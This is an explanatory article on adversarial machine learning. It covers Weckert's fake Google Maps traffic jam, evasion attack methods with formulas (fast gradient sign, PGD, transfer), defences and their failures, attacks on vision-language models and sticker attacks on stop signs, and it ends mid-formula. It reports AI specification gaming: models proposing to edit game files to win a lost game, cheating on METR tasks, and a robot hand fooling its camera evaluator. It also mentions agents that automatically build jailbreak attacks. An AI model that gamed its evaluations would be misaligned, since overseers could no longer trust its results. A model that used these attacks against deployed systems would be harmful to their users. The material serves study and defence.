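# How adversaries exploit the way AI systems misread the world

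## What it means to exploit a machine's reading of the world

Most AI systems measure one thing to decide about another. A camera system in a car measures pixel colours and reports a stop sign. A malware scanner measures features of a file and reports that the file is safe to open. These systems are useful because the measurement usually matches the thing being decided, but a person who learns where it doesn't can deliberately cause a wrong answer. The field that studies this is adversarial machine learning. Spam filters were an early target, and in 2004 researchers showed that carefully chosen messages could get past the simple statistical classifiers inside them. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,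 counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

### A traffic jam made of phones

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a small red handcart through Berlin. The cart held 99 smartphones, each with its own SIM card and running Google Maps navigation. Google Maps coloured the streets he walked along red, for heavy traffic, and issued jam alerts, although CNN observed that the roads in the footage appear empty. One of the false jams ran past Google's offices. The date of the walk is uncertain. The Next Web put it in the summer of 2019, while Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that Weckert kept the date secret to protect the Google accounts on the phones from retaliation.

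The trick works because Google Maps, like Waze, the navigation app that Google owns, infers speed and congestion from phones' location readings rather than observing cars, according to *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015). A dense group of phones moving slowly along a road usually means a queue of drivers, but Weckert produced the same pattern with a cart of phones. The map did not change if he stopped, so he had to keep the cart moving, often up and down the same street, and a single passing vehicle with Maps running returned the street to normal on the map, according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*. He told Vice that he spent an hour or two on each spot.

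The evidence for the stunt comes mostly from Weckert's own video and interviews, and 9to5Google warned at first that he might have faked it. Google did not dispute it. The company replied that it welcomed creative uses of Maps "via car or cart or camel", and that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet identify wagons. Android Authority reports that other people have since repeated the stunt, in one case with as few as 20 phones. There is less evidence that drivers took other routes because of it. Nobody seems to have counted them, and Weckert told Vice that the effect on traffic was a "subjective feeling".

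The 99 phones in the cart correctly reported that they were moving along the street at walking pace, but the system wrongly inferred that they were in cars.

A *specification* is the objective, rule or training signal that states what a system should do, as opposed to what its designer intended. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that a system relies on in place of the thing that matters, as the traffic map relied on slow phones in place of stuck cars. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels of specification: the ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. For a traffic map, the ideal is to mark the streets where drivers are stuck, and the design treats many slow devices in one place as evidence of a jam. On Weckert's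 streets, the revealed specification was a red line over an empty road. Rudner and Toner add that designers can seldom avoid using a proxy, because they can only express a simplified version of what they want in mathematics, and a good one is harder to find for more complex tasks.

Before the cart, researchers had faked traffic jams on Waze with software alone. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes how they created many "bot drivers" with good reputations and sent the service false GPS positions for them. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Waze had no good way to detect the false positions because, as *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* points out, no widely deployed tool authenticates a phone's location. Such a tool would stop the bots but not the cart, because the cart's phones really were where their readings placed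 them.

### The trained system and the outsider

People who train AI systems run into the same gap in their own systems. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of a specification without achieving its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues collected around 60 cases in *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Animals do this too. Rudner and Toner recount the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. It stored litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, earning a fish for each one.

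None of this requires malice, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, and in these cases the easiest way to raise it was not what the designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They expect it to grow as algorithms improve, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would never reach.

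Weckert was an outsider who didn't care about Google's score. He exploited a weakness in someone else's system for his own purposes, partly to make people think about how much of a city they give over to cars. But he and the trained system both searched for an input or action x with a high proxy value p(x) and a low true value v(x), judged by what the designer wanted. For the robot, p was the height of a block face and v was whether the blocks were stacked. For the cart, p was the evidence of a jam and v was the number of cars actually stuck, which was zero. A smuggler trying to get something past a detector is doing the same kind of search, with p as how harmless the input looks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this connection explicit in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they treat robustness to attackers as an instance of Goodhart's law,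 the observation that a metric stops being useful once someone makes it a target.

In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and a human evaluator judged its success from a camera view. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. This case is almost on the border between a system gaming its evaluation and an adversary attacking it, because an outsider who wanted to fool the evaluator would have staged the same picture.

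When a system in training exploits a loophole in its scoring rule, the designer controls both the system and the rule, and can rewrite the rule and train again. The designer doesn't control an outside adversary, who can watch the repair and look for a way around it. The system in training also receives its score repeatedly and can find the loophole by trial and error, while an outsider often has to work from whatever the finished product reveals.

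The distinction is becoming less clear with language models, because a model can now describe a loophole explicitly. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, calls specification gaming the AI equivalent of "thinking like an attacker". He gave three models a written description of a noughts-and-crosses game that was already lost, because the opponent threatened both diagonals and the model could block only one. The description also covered the files that ran the game and a command for editing them. Across six system prompts, o3-mini proposed editing the files in 37.1% of its answers, r1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%. With no system prompt, none of them did. With a prompt describing the model as a player that always finds a creative way to win, the rate across the three models was 77.3%. The models only stated what they would do, and a list of commands that includes "edit" partly invites its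 use, so these figures measure readiness to take an offered loophole more than skill at finding one. Newer models do act on the loopholes they find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

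### Random errors and chosen errors

Every detector makes mistakes, and engineers usually describe them with a rate. Imagine a filter that checks uploads for forbidden images and misses 1 in 10,000 of them. If ordinary users upload a million forbidden images, about 100 get through, scattered and unpredictable, and the operator may reasonably call that excellent. Now suppose one person finds one of those 100 images. If the filter gives the same answer to the same input, uploading that image a thousand times produces a thousand misses, when the error rate implies an average of 0.1. The filter fails every time for this person even though it still catches 99.99% of the forbidden images that ordinary users upload.

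Finding an image that the classifier misses takes work, but the attacker only has to do it once. If the classifier misses 1 in 10,000 forbidden images, someone trying them at random has a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ chance of finding a miss within n attempts, which is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. A computer can make that many attempts in an afternoon if nobody stops it. Attackers can also do better than guessing at random. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, even without access to the model's internals.

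The example is simplified. The operator may notice the repeated image and block it, or the filter may have a random element, so that the same image does not always pass. The error also has to be one the attacker can use. A filter that wrongly blocks harmless holiday photographs does not help someone trying to get forbidden ones through. Even so, an error rate is an average over the inputs that people happen to send, and it no longer applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues similarly warn that the standard test of a model, which measures its error on examples held back from the training data, will not necessarily expose the failures an attacker could exploit.

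Weckert's traffic jam began as an ordinary error. About three years before his interview in Android Authority, he was in a slow, dense crowd at a May Day demonstration in Berlin when he saw a huge traffic jam on Google Maps, though there were no cars nearby. The error had depended on a crowd happening to march. Once he realized, as he put it, "I don't need the people, I just need the smartphones," he could cause the same error on any street by pulling a cart of phones along it.

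The cart also defeated the usual remedy for random mistakes, combining many measurements. Suppose one slow phone in ten belongs to somebody on foot. If the phones were independent, the chance that all 99 in a street belonged to walkers would be 1 in 10⁹⁹, and a map could very safely show a traffic jam. But phones aren't independent when their owners walk together in a demonstration, or when one person pulls them all in a handcart. Ninety-nine readings under one person's control provide roughly as much information as one. The vehicle that drove past and cleared the false jam provided more information than the whole cart, because Weckert did not control it.

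### Threat models

How much a gap matters depends on who is trying to use it. Security researchers therefore write down a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It should also cover how many tries the attacker gets. Gilmer and colleagues, at Google Brain and Princeton, criticised other researchers for skipping this step. Many papers presented defences against barely visible changes to images as a contribution to security, but in their view few described an attacker who would need to keep the changes that small.

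A targeted attack aims to produce one particular error, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. Weckert's attack was targeted because he needed the map to show a traffic jam. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs only to stop the copyright filter from recognising it, so the attack is untargeted.

What an attacker can change varies much more than the early research on images assumed. In that research, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture and can make only changes too small for a person to notice. The boxing pirate can change far more. The video must remain recognisable as that match, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with heavy cropping or a recording of a television screen. Someone attacking a voice assistant through an advertisement can use any sound that will not alarm a person in the room.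 A malware author can submit any file that still does its damage. Weckert chose a bright red cart with a squeaking wheel, and he had no need for stealth because no person reviewed his phones' data before it reached the map.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including the numerical parameters set in training, and can calculate which change to an input will move the output furthest. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks this access and usually works by submitting inputs and studying the outputs. Some services return a confidence score, so the attacker can see whether the last change helped. Others return only the final decision, which slows the search but does not prevent it. The only output Weckert could see was the colour of the street. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise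 grey-box attacks, for instance by someone who knows a model's design but not its parameters. White-box attacks assume a very well-informed attacker, and researchers use them mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection because of *transfer*, the success of an attack built on one model against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, develops a white-box attack on it, and then tries that attack on the real target. This often works, apparently because different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between categories. The attacker may then need very few tries against the real system, so limiting queries gives little protection.

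An *adaptive attack* is one whose designer knows the defence and sets out to beat it. Any serious test of a defence needs one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers announcing defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attackers then breaking them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that it also matters who moves first. A defender can train a model to detect an attack after collecting samples of it, but if the defender releases a model first, the attacker has a fixed target and can work on it for as long as the stakes justify.

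Real attackers often use cruder methods than the theory allows for. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, which the attackers had made without optimisation, by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. We can't tell from this sample how common sophisticated attacks are, because an attack good enough to pass with high confidence would not have been marked as uncertain. But the study does show that a defender who prepares only for optimised attacks will miss those made with simple image edits.

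### Deceptive inputs, poisoned data and break-ins

Weckert gave a finished, working system an input that it would misread. Vassilev and colleagues class this kind of attack as *evasion*. In *poisoning*, the attacker instead interferes with training, most often by inserting or altering some of the data from which the model learns. Someone poisoning a traffic map might submit false journeys for months, until the system had learned that a fast road was normally slow. Some attacks, such as backdoor attacks, need both methods. The attacker first trains the model to react to a particular pattern and later presents an input that contains it. In an ordinary break-in, an intruder would use a stolen password or a software flaw to get into Google's computers and turn the street red on the map directly. Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins to conventional cybersecurity.

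The owner's options after an attack depend on which kind it was. After a break-in, the owner can shut the intruder out and restore a clean copy of the software. After poisoning, the owner can try to remove the bad data and train the model again. A deceptive input leaves nothing to restore, because it doesn't change the code, the model or the training data. In the logs it looks like normal customer use, and the same input will probably work again.

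## Invisible changes that alter what an image classifier sees

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "panda" to a picture. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Slightly altering those numbers can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person. Pictures altered this way are the best-known *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

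### The ostrich and the gibbon

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly. For each photograph x they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give a wrong label l of their choosing. They approximated it by having a computer minimise

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

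Here the loss is low when the network favours the label l, and the constant c sets how heavily a large change counts against the solution. The paper shows a randomly chosen set of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The researchers found such a change for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied.

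Random noise does far less damage than changes computed for a particular network. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but the network still classified 51% correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. The group suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but close to every point, like the rational numbers, so that a test set almost never contains one.

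A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the effect famous with a picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. They also rejected the comparison with rational numbers, arguing that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions, so an attacker only has to move in roughly the right direction.

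### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. This limit is the *perturbation budget*. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by

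ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·n·m

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε limits each pixel separately, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, the attack moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In a classifier that converts its score into a probability with a logistic curve, that is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. With every weight 0.01 in size, the score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why random noise can leave a classifier's answer unchanged when an attack of the same size changes it.

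Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change this large shows as a grey haze, though people can still read the digits.

### From one step to many

A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but many networks behave like one over short distances. Their most common component passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network as a whole consists of straight pieces joined together. Within one piece, the gradient takes over the role of the weights. The gradient is a list with one entry for each input, giving how fast the loss L rises as that input increases. Software already computes gradients in order to train networks, and an attacker with white-box access can run the same calculation on the picture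 in place of the network's parameters θ. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Because y is the correct label, raising the loss pushes the network away from the right answer. To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the method on a network that reads digits, again with ε at 0.25, the network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

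A one-step attack takes little computation but is crude, because the gradient at the original picture describes only the effect of very small changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates for this attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rates stayed between about 63% and 69% even as the limit on the change to each pixel rose sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

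The standard remedy is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps and checks the direction again before each one:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every input by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back any input that has gone more than ε from its original value, or outside the legal brightness range.
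5. Repeat from the second step.

As a formula, with Π standing for the correction in the fourth step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

In principle, this search could get stuck at a poor solution. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures. The runs ended at different altered pictures, but the final losses were nearly the same. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but conceded that the search could miss rare, much worse examples.

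### Why attacks transfer

An outsider usually can't compute the gradients of someone else's network, but may still fool it with changes designed for another network. This effect, called transfer, appeared in the first experiments. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network from the first half fooled one from the second only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers amplified the same changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%. Random noise of that strength caused errors 2.7% of the time. An attacker who relies on transfer can therefore compensate by making the changes somewhat larger.

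The networks also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network, then passed them to a simple linear classifier. When both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. Their weights therefore point in similar directions, and a change aligned with one network's weights is also aligned with another's. They added that this did not explain all of the mistakes.

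### What the fragile patterns are

Local linearity explains how small changes add up to a large one, but not why the directions that matter to a network look like static to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the static carries real information. Pictures of cats, for example, may share faint pixel patterns that people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so a network will use any pattern that helps it predict them.

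To make this precise, they define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it goes together with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

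A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Like the slow phones in the traffic map example, it is a proxy that is reliable until somebody interferes with it.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For example, the researchers altered a picture of a dog invisibly until a standard network labelled it a cat, then filed it under "cat". A person looking through the new collection would think nearly every label was wrong. The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It got 63.3% right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The network had evidently learned something from the altered pictures of dogs that helped it recognise real cats.

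One objection is that the altered pictures might also contain faint traces of visible cat features. Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A harder version of the experiment assigned every picture of one class to the same wrong class, so that any visible features in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer and would lower the test score. The network still got 43.7%, which answers the objection fairly well.

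Ilyas and colleagues also found that attacks transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures. This fits the idea that attacks transfer when two models rely on the same fragile patterns. They do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran built some that contain no useful features. These did not transfer to other models, and a network trained on them learned nothing.

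More recent work examines *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, so any further concepts must overlap with existing ones, and activating one concept slightly activates those it overlaps with. This usually does little harm because few concepts are active in any one picture, but an attacker can make many slightly active at once. Their small effects then add up, as small pixel changes do in a weighted sum. If 200 concepts each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "gibbon", as much as if a gibbon were fully present.

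This account works very well in small artificial networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made networks squeeze many classes through a narrow layer, calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps, and compared it with the attack PGD found. The similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. As the internal arrangements of separately trained networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that increasing superposition in toy networks generally made them easier to attack, and that training the same networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition.

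The evidence for real image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a way to turn superposition up or down in a full-sized network, so they could only show that the internal activity of networks hardened against attack is easier to break down into separate concepts. They still suspect that superposition may be the main cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, not necessary. The accounts are mostly compatible, since a network could learn fragile patterns from its data, store them in overlapping directions, and respond to them almost linearly. Of the experiments so far, the one with mislabelled pictures is the hardest to explain away, because it used real images and few people would have guessed the result.

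### Training on attacks

If ordinary training ignores attackers, the obvious repair is to include one. Adversarial training replaces each training picture with an attacked version and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the attack, looks for the allowed change δ that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer part, the training, adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that worst-case loss. Each round runs PGD against the current network and then updates the network on the resulting pictures. With seven attack steps per picture, a round takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

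Training a classifier on a weak attack may not protect it from a stronger one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks, which cut its error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces and had no resistance to PGD.

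*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each value, which became the standard budget. Their network, trained against PGD, scored as follows:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
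| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer from a separately trained copy (PGD, 7 steps) | 64.2% |
| Transfer from a copy trained only on ordinary pictures (PGD, 7 steps) | 86.0% |

The network was less accurate on ordinary pictures than the same design after normal training, which reached 95.2%. An attacker with full access to the network still succeeded more than half the time, though attacks developed using only a normally trained copy had almost no effect. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

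Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues) reported a robust accuracy of about 74% at the same budget, using a much larger network and a lot of artificially generated training data. The paper estimated that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that people would do no better, because some of the attacked pictures no longer clearly show the original object. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a change of 8 steps out of 255 can be enough to obscure the object. This flaw in the test explains part of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, but not most of it.

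### A guarantee made from noise

A robust accuracy of 74% means only that the attacks somebody tried failed on 74% of the pictures. A certified defence instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. Multiplying their figures for the eight layers with weights gives a limit of nearly 800,000 times for the whole network, which is far too loose to rule out a change of label.

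Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found a practical method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It leaves the network as it is and changes how one uses it. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common label. An attacker who shifts the picture slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much. If the winning label has a probability of at least p₁ among the noisy copies, and every other label has at most p₂, the vote stays the same for any change shorter than

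R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This R isn't comparable with ε because it limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by about 3 brightness steps out of 255. The usual budget of 8 steps per input allows a length of about 1.74, well outside the guarantee. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly moves each input by less than half a step.

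More noise would widen the guarantee, but it also makes the object harder for the network to recognise, which lowers p₁. The operator must run the network thousands of times to estimate the probabilities, and because these are estimates, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Still, this is the only defence in this section that a cleverer attack of the same size cannot break.

### Defences that did not hold

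Most published defences had no such proof, and many failed soon after publication, often because they damaged the gradient without removing the errors. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value before the picture reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. The defender reports high robust accuracy, but pictures that fool the network still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing which way to change the picture, then put it back when testing the result. If the defence adds a random step, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

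*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on damaged gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was among the defences that held. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences, across this study and two earlier ones by Carlini and Wagner, that proved weaker than their inventors had reported.

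By then, researchers knew to test their defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the newer defences they chose. The defences' inventors had often adapted their attacks only superficially, for example by running a standard method that did not target the part of the system that provided the defence.

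It is a warning sign when a defence does better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one, because the stronger attacker can always imitate the weaker. Gilmer and colleagues describe papers that report such results, including higher accuracy against attackers who can see inside the model than against those who can't. This usually means that the stronger attack got stuck. The researchers doubt that checking for such results will be enough, because there is no known efficient way to compute the true worst case in general.

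Breaking a defence used to take a specialist some time, but AI agents may greatly reduce the human work involved. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can attack published image defences on their own by writing and running the code. Because these defences come from real research, a model that did well would be producing publishable research. *AutoAdvExBench* describes this as hard but feasible for the models of early 2025, since image defences are usually much easier to break than conventional security systems.

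A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents could also devise new attack algorithms. The agents had a library of existing attacks, the earlier results and a fixed amount of computing time, and they repeatedly proposed, coded and tested improvements with no human involved. Their best algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without the library, so much of their success came from recombining known ideas. The attacks tried to make language models answer forbidden requests or follow planted instructions, so the result doesn't directly show that agents can break image defences. But white-box attacks on images involve the same kind of search, and a computer can score each attempt immediately. Defenders should probably assume that an adaptive attack no longer requires weeks of an expert's time.

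### Pixel attacks on vision-language models

A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and answers in text. It uses an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of numbers for the language model to use. The model has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker can instead alter a picture of one thing until its numbers resemble those of another. The companies behind the leading models keep their encoders private, so the attacker usually works on several public encoders at once and relies on the alteration transferring to the private one.

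Li and colleagues tried this against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). They matched small, randomly chosen regions of the picture to a target image and reported success rates above 90%, where success meant that the model's description resembled a description of the target. So models many thousands of times larger than AlexNet still had the weakness found in 2013. However, the budget was 16 steps out of 255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and a careful viewer can sometimes see changes of that size. All three models are also now old, so the figure doesn't show how often the same attack would fool their successors.

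### Whether attackers need invisible changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the changes to a picture too small to notice, and found no convincing example. They reviewed the cases other researchers had suggested. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, without knowing any machine learning. If a driver altered a number plate so that a traffic camera misread it, the photograph would only go to a human reviewer, and a clear spray that overexposes the plate would work better. A forger who fools a cheque-reading machine still has to get past the bank teller who later compares the image with the transaction.

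They also propose a test without perturbations, in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of ordinary pictures wrong, against 4.8% for the same design after normal training, so an attacker would find an error two to three times as quickly.

ε is also an imperfect measure of visibility. If an attacker shifts a picture sideways by one pixel, no one will notice, but many pixel values change by far more than 8 steps. A network can therefore resist every change within the budget and still fail on others that are just as hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues tested this with the strongest digit classifier of the time, also by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 89.3% accuracy under their hardest attack. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background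 and left the digit plainly readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across each image at a random angle, using no information about the network, and half the time caused an error within six tries.

One reply came from Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, who disagreed with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and carry them over to other models. The pictures that the one-step attack produces are a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, but an attacker can generate them directly. He thought a designer should estimate how often an attacker will be present and use that to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

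On CIFAR-10, for example, assume that a normally trained network gets 95.2% of images right without an attacker and none right with one, while an adversarially trained network gets 87.3% and 45.8%. If an attacker is behind a share p of the inputs, the two do equally well when 95.2(1 − p) = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p, or when p is about 15%. Below that share, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall. Another defence, which the paper takes from work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, matches the undefended network at 7.1%. Few services face attackers that often, but the calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a single successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

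Another reply is that the research was never only about security. Goodfellow says he and his colleagues meant small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. The research has worked well as a way to learn what networks pick up from data, and led to the experiment with mislabelled pictures, but it has done less to improve security. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the best solutions involve training directly against the chosen kind of perturbation and don't seem to protect against anything else.

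Vision-language models may supply the case that Gilmer and colleagues were missing in 2018, in which an attacker has a reason to keep the change inconspicuous. A seller could post a product photograph that looks normal to shoppers but that an AI shopping assistant describes as a better product. Shoppers and the assistant look at the same picture, so the seller has to avoid making shoppers suspicious. The change can still be visible as long as shoppers won't question it, which leaves far more room than 8 steps out of 255.

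## Stickers on traffic signs and the cars that read them

The attacks on image classifiers described so far change a picture after the camera has taken it. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car usually can't alter that picture, but they can change the scene in front of the camera. Traffic signs are an easy target because they stand unguarded beside public roads and the driver-assistance systems in many new cars read them.

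In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and mostly ignore. The only car in the experiment carried a smartphone that filmed the sign, although headlines announced that stickers could confuse self-driving cars. A visible printed pattern like this, optimised to mislead a vision model, is called an *adversarial patch*.

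### What a printed pattern has to survive

A pattern printed for a street sign has to be visible, because a camera may not register changes too small for people to see. It also has to work from the many distances and angles at which an approaching car photographs the sign, and in light that changes with the weather and time of day. Printers can't reproduce every colour that a computer might choose, and the attacker can alter the sign but not the trees or buildings behind it.

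Eykholt and colleagues put all of this into one optimisation problem. They looked for the pattern δ that minimises

λ·‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + average over i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)

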